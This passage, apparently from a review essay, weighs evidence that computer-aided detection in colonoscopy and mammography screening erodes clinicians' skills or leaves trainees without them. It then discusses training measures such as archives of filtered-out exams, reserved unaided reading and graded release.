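Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside that interval. One possible explanation is that endoscopists search less carefully when they expect to have the software's help again soon, and recover once it is permanently removed. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, since they found no more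 polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura's group in which unaided detection did not decline.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study and the Norwegian one share an author, Yuichi Mori. The Polish team has since described its work as hypothesis-generating.

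For beginners, the colonoscopy evidence is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with computer-aided detection and three who had trained without it. Over each endoscopist's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies, the group trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The software-trained group also spent about a minute longer on each inspection, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look closely.

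But each group had only three people, so individual talent could explain the gap. If endoscopists' detection rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two groups of three would differ by this much by chance about one time in five. The Norwegian result for inexperienced endoscopists is also uncertain. They had about 17 more months of experience by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

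More importantly, the software marked spots in the bowel, but these trainees still examined every patient, so they saw as much healthy tissue as trainees always have. A filter that clears 71% of mammograms, by contrast, removes healthy cases from the queue. No published study seems to have compared radiologists trained on a filtered queue with radiologists trained on the full stream.

Skill loss and missing skill also need to be measured differently. A programme can measure skill loss by comparing experienced readers with their own past results. Trainees have no earlier results, so the programme needs a comparison group that learned on unfiltered work. Such a group will be harder to find each year after the filter is introduced.

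### What training programmes could do

Professional bodies have begun to address skills, but mostly for people who use software as an aid. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (2026), a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns that operators who don't have to stay actively engaged may rely too much on AI and make more errors. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe use of AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov note in a letter on the Polish study that there is little evidence behind guidelines of this kind.

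Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, lists nine things to teach in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026). He tells residents to form their own reading before opening the software's output and to write down every disagreement with it. He cites an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly cleared an exam. His advice should help when the resident and the software read the same exam, but it can't help with exams the filter never shows the resident. Pesapane says none of the nine items is about finding the cancer, so residents would have to learn that elsewhere.

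A programme could keep an archive of exams that its filter would now clear, with a record of what happened to the women afterwards, and have trainees read them. At the 39 seconds that German radiologists spent on exams tagged normal, 1,000 such exams would take about 11 hours. Trainees would be slower at first, but the time needed would still be small. They could also see the right answer immediately after reading each exam, which isn't possible in real screening.

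The tests so far are small and short. *Improving Abnormality Detection on Chest Radiography Using Game-Like Reinforcement Mechanics* reports on a rapid-fire game with chest X-rays that took about 20 minutes. The 25 untrained players improved from 59.1% to 64.9% correct, while the 35 trained players hardly improved. The study had no control group, so it is hard to know whether the second set of X-rays was simply easier. Training can also teach the range of normal variation explicitly. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* describes lessons on which fingerprint features are common and which are rare.

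An archive should probably start with clear examples of both kinds and add subtler ones later. Its share of positives also matters, because the students in van Geel's experiment based their criterion on it. Most teaching sets would need far more normal cases than they have.

Before joining the real queue, a trainee could practise on a copy of it with known answers. The copy needs a realistic mix of cases. In *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, Hardy, Flintham and Snaith (2016) found that radiographers caught 87.1% of abnormalities on a test set with many of them and 78.5% on one that mirrored their clinical workload. The confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 0.4 to 16.8 points, but a programme that tested trainees on a set with many abnormalities could move them to the real queue too early.

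A screening programme could set aside a random tenth of all exams for trainees to read without seeing the software's scores. In a programme with 100,000 exams a year, trainees would read 10,000, of which the Norwegian filter would have cleared about 7,100. At 39 seconds each, the cleared exams would add about 77 hours of reading a year across all trainees, plus a senior reader's time to check whatever they flagged. This would also help check the filter, though only about two of the cleared exams would contain a cancer of the kind radiologists find at screening.

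Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal for experienced doctors. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, they recommend scheduled practice with the software off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that doctors who hand over part of a task are reallocating their skills, which is dangerous only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the software is missing or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar practice sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to wait for the software's markers.

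**Graded release.** A trainee could begin with archived cases, move on to a mixed queue and take the hardest cases last, with a test at each step on cases whose correct answers are known. The tests have to be fairly long, because a score on 100 cases gives only a rough estimate of a trainee's ability.

Nobody seems to have tried the whole sequence in a controlled trial. Among van Geel's students, specificity had a standard deviation of about 15 points within each group. With that much variation, a trial would need about 35 trainees per group to reliably detect a 10-point difference. Much of the variation came from testing students on only 12 normal X-rays, so a longer test would require fewer trainees, but the trial would probably still need several hospitals.
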